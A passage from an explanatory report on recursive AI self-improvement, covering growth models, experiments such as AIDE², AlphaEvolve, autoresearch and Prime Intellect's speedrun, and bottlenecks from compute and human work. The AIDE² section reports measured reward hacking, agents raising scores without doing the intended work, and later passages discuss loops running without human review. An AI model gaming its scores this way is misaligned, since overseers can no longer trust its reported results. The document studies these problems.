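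Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. The loops that could speed up AI research take from seconds, for changes to scaffolds, to decades, for new chipmaking technology. The quickest loops change only a small part of the process and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic than Ord about shortening the slow parts. If a training run took two months and developers made training 30 times more efficient, they could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Eth and Davidson therefore think that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Like Ord, they don't expect training times to shrink forever, but they disagree with him about how far the times could fall before reaching a limit.

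### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Growth can also speed up forever without approaching infinity at any particular date. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite on every future date. This kind of growth is easy to miss because in continuous equations like Jones's, any exponent above 1 makes growth reach infinity at a finite date. Ord finds that it becomes the normal form of super-exponential growth once each round of improvement takes time.

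Shrinking doubling times do not necessarily mean that capability will become infinite by some date. Suppose every round of improvement takes a year, and capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and rises 16-fold in the third. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months and then to three months, but capability is still finite at every date because only one round happens each year.

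Ord finds the following path plausible. Before AI contributes much, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can hardly get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. This path assumes that each round raises capability by the same percentage. If each round added the same absolute amount, growth would settle into a straight line instead of the faster exponential.

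Under this account, the danger depends mainly on how short the rounds become and how high the ceiling is, so growth can be dangerous without ever becoming infinite.

His result also means that measuring whether a loop passes the threshold this year cannot show whether it will pass later, because the loop could weaken or strengthen. Whether performance appears to become infinite also depends on the measure. The time a system runs between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, while its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has a similar flaw, because it could become infinite for a system that still could not learn new skills as efficiently as a person.

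### A reproduction number for AI research

Strength and speed appear as separate quantities in a model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His central measure resembles the reproduction number of a disease, or the number k in Fermi's reactor:

R = χa/σ

The symbol a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. The symbol χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is greater than 1, but its effect fades if R is less than 1.

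This condition is close to the earlier one, with χ as the main addition. If the AI researchers in Jones's equation could put all their results to use, χ would be 1, a would be λ and σ would be β, so R would equal λ/β. If a is 3 and σ is 2, improvements fade when half the benefit survives (R = 0.75) and grow when 80% survives (R = 1.2). A company could therefore cross the threshold by clearing a backlog of unreviewed code, without a more capable model.

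In Burtsev's basic model, adding chips or researchers makes everything faster but leaves R unchanged. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence of whether a loop has passed the threshold.

The length of a round limits how fast the effect can grow, because an improvement can multiply by at most R in each round, however much computing power a company has. If R is 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year with six-month rounds, or about fivefold with three-month rounds. Ord's minimum generation time would therefore limit even a strong loop.

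Burtsev simulated several values of a, with six-month rounds and progress that gets harder towards a fixed limit. He marked two points on the way to the limit, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one for superintelligence:

| Feedback strength, a | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
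| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration and based the 24-year starting point on expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, so the dates are not forecasts. Comparing the rows is more useful, because it shows that feedback can greatly speed up progress without causing anything that looks like an explosion. At a = 0.5, R stays below 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback. At a = 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops below it again before AGI, yet the simulation reaches superintelligence in about a quarter of the time it takes without feedback.

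Several laboratories can also pass the threshold together when none does so alone. Suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two. The combined R is 1.1. Progress that spreads through many groups, as Hanson pictures it, can therefore accelerate if the groups learn enough from one another. Researchers who measure only one company could miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

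### What laboratories would have to publish

Most of the missing numbers exist only inside AI companies, or would require experiments that only they can run. These are the quantities that would do most to settle whether the loop can sustain acceleration:

| Quantity | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
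| Research spending on staff, experiments and inference, and the price of each | How fast research effort is growing, and how much of it is AI labour |
| Research output with an older model and with its successor | Whether one index point adds more or less than 15% |
| Share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model | How much of the benefit survives development |
| Time between generations, for both pre-training and reinforcement learning | How fast the loop can run |
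| Progress on a fixed problem with increasing numbers of AI agents | How well AI researchers work in parallel |
| Gains that come from other companies' work | Whether the industry has a stronger loop than any single company |

The comparison of two models is the most valuable, because it would replace the weakest number in the calibration. A company could randomly assign research teams to an older or a newer model and compare their research progress. Comparing lines of code would not be enough, because a team can write far more code without finding better algorithms. Surveys of staff would be cheaper, but as with the fourfold figure, people may misjudge how much AI helps them.

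A company could measure how far AI labour can replace experimental compute by giving teams random amounts of each. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Trammell proposes testing the limits of parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

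Companies would need to publish these figures repeatedly. If a loop is near the threshold, a small measurement error could put it on the wrong side, and a single result would not show whether the loop was getting stronger or weaker. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would reveal less about their methods than a full account of their research would.

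## What AI has built for its own development, from agent software to chips

The leading laboratories publish few of these figures, but smaller companies and university researchers have published detailed accounts of experiments on single levels of the stack. Many of these experiments show AI improving a tool that AI developers use. Far fewer test whether the improved tool then helped to make the next improvement, as it must for improvements to compound.

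### Agents that rewrite agent software

Scaffolds are the easiest level to study, because an agent can edit the code around its own model and run the new version immediately. An early example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 used tests instead. A coding agent edited its own code, the system tried the new version on programming problems, and an archive kept the working versions as starting points for later ones. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%, with no change to the underlying model.

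The design was based on the assumption that an agent better at programming would also be better at reprogramming itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a follow-up paper, found a mismatch between the two abilities. Its method therefore evaluates an agent by the scores of its descendants.

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, ran a more demanding test in 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², which has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results, rewrites the research agent's code and tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks. The system keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees. Because the budget is fixed, a version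 can't score higher by spending more on computing.

In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of an agent and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two of the successes came in the first six attempts, and the other five took 79 more. This fits the view that easy improvements are found first, although seven successes are too few to establish a trend. Two repeat runs kept fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

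The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. One of them involved speeding up or refining a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the original tasks. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

Most of the accepted changes solved problems that engineers of such agents know well. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, and its prompts contained the full history of earlier attempts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Another change, a rule against choosing solutions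 with lucky scores, never altered a choice.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. On a separate set of 38 cases, the rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although the system had not selected for this. The rate for the human-built agent was 39%. The system also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed.

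### Whether a better agent is a better improver

In the main AIDE² run, the human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites. The research agents got better at research, but none of them worked on its own successor. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which the agent from step 47 took over the outer loop. They compared it with the human-built agent in three 50-step runs each, with both improving the same starting agent.

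On average, the runs ended at 0.780 with the AI-built improver and 0.782 with the human-built one. The AI-built improver reached its final range after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were only three runs with each improver. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a technology company's summary of the work, Weco rates such systems on its own scale. AIDE² has reached the first level, "Net Positive", but not the second, "Ignition", at which an improved agent becomes a better improver.

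The main run and both sides of the ignition test finished close to 0.78. This may be about the limit of what scaffold changes can achieve with this model on these tasks. If so, a faster improver would reach the limit sooner without raising it, as in the shrinking column of the first section's table.

Other scaffolds have made existing models cheaper to use or more capable. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) used automated research loops to find four changes to a coding scaffold that cut the text passing through the models by 45% to 49% and the cost by about a third, with comparable performance on a 51-task test. A laboratory could then run about 50% more experiments for the same money. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% with its self-improving scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, one of the ARC Prize's reasoning tests, above the reported score of human experts.

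AI-written additions to scaffolds don't always help, though. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a benchmark of "skills", which are written procedures, often with code, that an agent loads when it needs them. Skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. AIDE² may have done better largely because it tested its ideas and threw away more than nine in ten of them.

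### Kernels and compilers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known case of AI improving the code that AI models run on. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google used it to find faster kernels, better scheduling for its data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. Chen and colleagues call it "the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development".

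Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so the system sped up the training of the models it runs on, but a saving of 1% would hardly affect how soon the next improvement arrived.

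Similar work has since become routine. According to the newsletter Turing Post, OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise the kernels it runs in production and to improve a small model for speculative decoding, in which the small model guesses the next few words and a large model checks them all at once. This is faster than having the large model write them one by one. OpenAI's engineers have also changed their tools to suit AI models, which increasingly do the programming. Gluon, their newer language for GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), lets the programmer make many decisions that their older language makes automatically.

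Turing Post cautions that faster code lowers the cost of running a model without making the model more capable. The saving becomes part of a feedback loop only if it makes later research more effective, for instance by paying for experiments that researchers would otherwise skip.

AI agents can now also write a compiler from scratch. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) describes a run of more than 120 hours in which over 1,000 short-lived agents built a compiler for the C programming language. The compiler has about 250,000 lines, passed all of one standard test suite and most of two others, and cost $44 in model charges. Each agent worked on a small part and then stopped, and later agents continued from the accepted code. The project was infrastructure in the sense that it outlasted every agent that worked on it. But the experiment did not use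 the compiler to develop AI, so it does not demonstrate a complete self-improvement loop.

Engineers can estimate how fast a kernel could run on given hardware. Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving superintelligence, tested its automated research system on 235 kernels, scored so that 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the system raised the average score from a previous best of 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the gap to that limit. If each later round also closed 18% of the remaining gap, the next two gains would be about 0.045 and 0.037.

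### Contests to train small models

In 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized automated experiments on training code with a small program called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. The agent can run about 100 experiments overnight. In a two-day run, Karpathy's agent found around 20 helpful changes, all of which also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left the program running overnight on company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

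Recursive entered two contests of this kind. In one based on Karpathy's program, its system beat the best solution from a public collaboration among dozens of people and hundreds of agents. Training with Recursive's solution reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as training with that earlier solution. In the other contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Recursive cut the record by just under 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

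By contrast, Anthropic has reported that Claude can make training code about 52 times faster, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Many people had already tuned the speedrun, whereas Anthropic's internal test of automated AI research trains a model on ordinary processors. A large speedup on inefficient code doesn't show how much faster a frontier laboratory's best code could become.

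The largest public test of how far agents get by themselves is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026). The company ran 18 models 153 times on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each run had eight GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. These are the best results for some of the models:

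| Model | Days of work | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.6 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 3,234 | 8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the running times differ and two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day. But the stronger models kept their lead when Prime Intellect compared them at equal time or an equal number of experiments. Better models therefore seem to develop better methods, at least for training a very small model.

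Progress slowed within a run. Fable 5 removed 280 steps in its first 24 hours and 284 over about the next seven and a half days. It was also catching up with people, who had already shown that 2,600 steps were enough. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method.

The agents mostly found the same ideas, but the better agents ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier method, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run or mistook their own bugs for flaws in the idea.

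Several agents also built tools for themselves as they worked. Kimi K3 wrote functions for launching experiments and restoring a clean starting point, and later a small numerical test setup for adjusting one part of the training method. The test setup produced settings that looked almost perfect but made real training slightly worse. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Agent, slightly better than the 2,974 it reached with its developer's scaffold, but the difference is within the noise.

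Agents did worse in earlier or smaller tests. Prime Intellect cites one by the company Intology, in which agents with about 2.7 days of computing recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. The choice of models may partly explain this result, since the weakest models in Prime Intellect's test also closed less than 10% of the gap.

Agents may do better when they can learn from others' work. In a talk on Conffab, a site for conference videos, Weco's chief executive described entering an agent called Aiden in Parameter Golf, a public contest. Aiden could read research papers and other contestants' entries, and it set seven records in about 22 days. This fits Hanson's view that innovations accumulate across a community, though here the community included an AI agent.

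### Tasks, data and whole training runs

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks, each with a way to score the model's attempts. Models can now make many of these tasks. In a method called R-Zero, two copies of one base model start with no human-written tasks. One copy, the Challenger, learns to set problems at the limit of what the other, the Solver, can do. The Solver trains on these problems, and as it improves, the Challenger has to find harder ones.

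This comes closer to a true feedback loop than most scaffold experiments, and it works well when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Without careful control, it tends to fail. Challengers often settle on a narrow range of problems that earn them rewards, leaving the Solver little new to learn. Chen and colleagues also cite training runs for code in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to almost zero, even though the tests scored every answer correctly.

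Agents have also run larger parts of training. A system called A-Evolve-Training managed the whole post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds lasting several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the runs and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

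During the run, the system detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while results on the outside test stayed flat. It then began to treat a high internal score as a warning. This is encouraging, because a loop that follows a misleading measure can run for weeks without improving anything. People had still chosen the goal and the range of changes the system could try.

Some systems alternate between levels. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists that first improves its scaffold while the model stays fixed, then trains the model inside the better scaffold. The trained model can then make use of further changes to the scaffold. The compounding argument depends on this link between levels, but the paper supports it with case studies, which cannot show how much each round adds to the next.

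Companies have started to release products that their own AI helped build. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that Recursive's AI did much to build a small coding model. However, a model that fits on a laptop is unlikely to drive Recursive's next round of research.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built the Claude agents that outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Turing Post reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated AI research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Both projects automate research work but leave the choice of problem to people.

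### Chip design and its disputed gains

AI systems help to design chips, but AI research benefits only after a factory has made the chip and a data centre has installed it. AlphaEvolve, for example, simplified circuits for Google's AI chips. Removing unnecessary parts from a circuit can save space and power, but it changes only one part of the chip, whose speed also depends on memory, manufacturing and connections to other chips.

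The best-known claim about AI in chip design concerns floorplanning, the arrangement of a chip's large components. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system could produce floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google has used the method for its own AI chips. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older optimisation techniques and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had left out the pre-training in which the system learns from earlier chips, and had used much less computing power.

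The dispute may matter little for the feedback loop. Even if Google's account is right, the system saves engineers time on only one stage of design, and manufacturing takes as long as before.

### Revenue, computing power and electricity

The outermost loop is economic. Revenue from better models pays for more chips and electricity. On the spending side, Recursive agreed in July 2026 to pay Amazon's cloud business $410 million over several years to run its automated research system. That is about what it costs to develop one leading model from scratch. In the announcement by Amazon (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that the company's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run by themselves.

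The loop closes only if Recursive's automated research earns enough to pay for the next contract, or at least leads investors to expect that it will. The contract does not show that this has happened.

Most of the industry's growth in computing power comes from higher spending. Estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply that computing power grows 3.75-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth. To sustain this for long without investors' money, revenue would have to grow as fast as spending, unless a larger share of it went to computing. For now, much of the growth reflects what investors expect AI to earn later.

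Renting existing chips is much faster than waiting for new factories and power lines, but when everyone is trying to expand, some of the rented chips would otherwise have gone to others.

### Few of these loops are closed

The survey by Chen and colleagues puts these experiments in proportion. Its 1,250 papers, from 2024 to 2026, fall into five groups:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Systems that improve while in use, including their scaffolds | 393 |
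| Models that help to train themselves | 340 |
| Better ways for AI to judge results | 318 |
| AI that does research | 139 |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 |

Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who approves an improvement. In a closed loop, the system generates, tests and adopts changes without human review. A bounded process, in their terms, improves something against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests. Nearly all the papers study bounded processes whose results people still check. Closed loops are rare in every group, and rarest where a system also rewrites its own standard of success, though the survey gives no exact count.

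AIDE²'s loop was closed, in that no person approved its rewrites during the eight days, but it was also bounded, because the same hidden tests determined whether each rewrite was accepted. The system could become very good at what the tests measured, but it had no way to detect whether they were still worth passing.

The survey is a sample that leans towards recent work, with 74% of the papers from 2026. One person sorted all the papers. The survey also misses unpublished work at the leading companies, which may include the most advanced loops. But the published work matches what people in the field say happens in practice. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that humans still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that developers have to check its work because it often invents things that don't function.

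Reliable checking seems to matter more than which level of the stack is being improved. Chen and colleagues observe that loops improve most when a proof checker or a test can catch mistakes, less when another model acts as judge, and least when a model relies on its own confidence. In one experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they had already written. After a single outside check in the third round, their revisions began adding new information again.

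In another survey with the same main title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) similarly concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has yet established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Cycle lengths, gains and ceilings

The levels differ greatly in how long one cycle takes and in how much room is left:

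| Level | Length of one cycle | Gain so far | Known ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | About two hours per attempt and a day per success in AIDE² | Score up from 0.703 to 0.778 | What the fixed model can do, perhaps near 0.78 on these tasks |
| Kernels | Hours to days of automated search | 18% of the remaining gap closed by Recursive, and 1% off Gemini's training time from AlphaEvolve | The speed of the hardware |
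| Training methods for small models | Minutes per experiment, days per contest entry | 17% fewer steps in Prime Intellect's test | Unknown, but the human record is still ahead |
| Data and post-training | A week or more per round in A-Evolve-Training | Within 0.01 of the best human entry | The quality of the checks |
| Chips | A year or more | Simpler circuits and faster floorplans, of disputed value | Physics and manufacturing |
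| Revenue and power | Months for rented chips, years for new plants | Spending up about 2.5-fold a year, mostly with investors' money | Investors' patience, factories and electricity |

Scaffolds and kernels have the quickest improvement cycles but the least room for improvement. The slower levels have more room, but growth of the kind in Ord's theorem would also require their cycles to keep getting shorter.

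Experiments support some of the links between levels. AlphaEvolve's kernel, an improvement in low-level code, shortened the training of later models. AIDE²'s final agent wrote better machine learning code than its ancestor did with the same model and budget, which links the scaffold to research results. In Prime Intellect's contest, the strongest models also found the best training methods.

There is little evidence that improvements found on small models also work on frontier models. Karpathy's changes still worked in a model with twice as many layers, but a frontier model is thousands of times larger, and Prime Intellect says methods from its speedrun may not scale. Nobody has shown that AI-designed circuits measurably sped up AI research, or measured how much extra revenue AI-made improvements bring in.

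The most important link is the one from a better improver to a still better one, because without it every level could improve once and then stop. The ignition test examined this link directly but was inconclusive. A clear answer would need many more runs, each followed by tests on fresh benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues found too expensive but a frontier laboratory could afford.

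## Whether computing power, data or human work would hold the loop back

Even if each AI researcher reliably built a better one, the loop could slow down because research also needs other inputs, such as experiments, training data or a person's decision. An input is a bottleneck when it is so hard to replace that more of everything else adds little.

### How a slow part caps the whole

If AI makes 80 days of a 100-day research project ten times faster and leaves the other 20 days unchanged, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 days of work took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project can never go more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

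The cap rises if AI takes over some of the slow part. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. Most of the speedup therefore comes as the automated share approaches 100%.

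*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that the human share of the work shrinks as the loop runs. When technology improves by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) percent. If μ is 1, each doubling of technology halves that share. In the 100-day project, the human part would fall from 20% to 10% and then 5%, and the cap would rise from 5 to 10 and then 20. If μ is 0.25, technology has to become 16 times better to halve the human share. Nobody has measured μ for AI research, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The paper also leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, which could hold back even a laboratory with no human researchers.

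### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The 100-day calculation assumes that nobody changes the plan. But a team with plenty of researchers and few chips could think harder about which experiments to run, or test its ideas on smaller models. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. They call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

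The table shows what happens to total research effort when a laboratory gets more researchers, human or AI, but no more experimental compute. It assumes that labour starts with 80% of the weight and compute with 20%.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 times the effort | 67 times | None |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 40 times | None |
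| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same numbers as the 100-day project. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the elasticity affects a loop with fixed compute. If it is above 1, growth explodes if λ exceeds β, the condition from Jones's equation. If it is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as technology improves. A fixed group of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

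They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations gives one firm's headcount, wages, compute and chip rental price for one year. If firms shift strongly towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and human work are substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. With raw computing power as the input, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean that computing power does not hold the loop back. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which computing power would hold the loop back most.

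The two answers differ because chips got cheaper while models got bigger. If the price of a computation halves but the largest models need four times as many computations, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Over the decade, firms spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If computing power is what matters, they were buying much more of something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with a good substitute. If full-size experiments are what matter, they were spending a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

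The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every firm and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year. A constant error would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could invalidate the second estimate, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

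Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Chan and colleagues write that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the method. They also warn that small tests may become less informative as the gap in size between them and the largest models grows. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage from small tests would not remove the bottleneck, so the extrapolations would have to keep getting better.

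### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Training compute could also limit the loop. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the pre-training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, built small modern models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same result. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, which was less than the factor of 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale was below a factor of 100.

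Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Its advantage grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could reconstruct. The extrapolation is long, because the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2023.

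If training compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would mostly stop too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study, in which algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. At a fixed, small amount of compute, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

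Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case of a compute bottleneck with a formula in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing, so any better algorithms that automated researchers found would not help until the company got more chips.

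The finding also makes estimates of r in Jones's equation less reliable, because they are based on how fast efficiency grew in the past. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained the same recent kind of transformer on more chips every year and discovered nothing, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a slightly older kind of transformer. Some past gains credited to researchers may therefore have come from larger machines. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could also miss the best ideas, since an algorithm that helps only at large scale may look mediocre in a small test.

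Cunningham and colleagues accept that efficiency gains have favoured large scale, but they suggest another explanation, that developers expected to have more compute every year and so looked for algorithms that would use it well, with little reason to improve small training runs. On this account, if the supply of chips stopped growing, or if a company told its AI researchers to make progress with a fixed number of chips, developers would look for algorithms that suit that number.

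Some evidence supports this reply. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a speedup of about 2.5-fold a year on a fixed target, and much of it came from people competing to make small training runs faster. But training time also falls when code runs faster on the same chips, a gain that Gundlach and colleagues did not count. GPT-2 is also very weak by today's standards, so the result doesn't show that a fixed number of chips could keep producing new capabilities.

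Forethought argues that the dependence on scale could make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new algorithms available, a loop that starts with far more chips than exist today might find much more to improve than past researchers did. Past progress could then either overstate or understate what the loop would achieve.

### Growth spurts and low-hanging apples

AI is also likely to speed up some parts of model development much more than others. A kernel might run at 50% of the speed the hardware allows. If AI removes half of the remaining inefficiency in each round, the kernel reaches 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.75%, which are speed gains of 50%, 17% and 7%. If such kernels take up half the time of a training run, bringing them to full speed makes the whole run only a third faster.

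In what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, AI speeds up one part of the work, and for a while the loop may even pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Then that part nears its limit, and the other parts determine how fast the loop can go. The researchers expect the largest boosts where testing an idea takes little computing power, as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller ones where it takes a large training run, as with new network designs. A measurement taken during a spurt would make the loop look stronger than it is over the long run.

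*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a similar limit with a person and a robot picking apples from one tree. The robot is fast and cheap but reaches only the lower branches. If 60% of the apples are within its reach, it quickly picks those and stops with 40% left, and a second robot of the same height could not reach any of the rest. A person who picks half of the remaining apples each month, wherever they hang, has 50% left after one month and 25% after two, and so overtakes the robot during the second month.

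In this example the robot adds the equivalent of about 1.3 months of human work, whether it goes before or after the person. This gain comes once, and the person then continues at the old rate. Many models of AI research assume instead that AI permanently multiplies the speed of human researchers. Under the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI brings a jump, and progress looks smooth only because new generations arrive often and human discoveries keep exposing new easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents of March 2026 brought a jump equal to between a week and a month of professional work.

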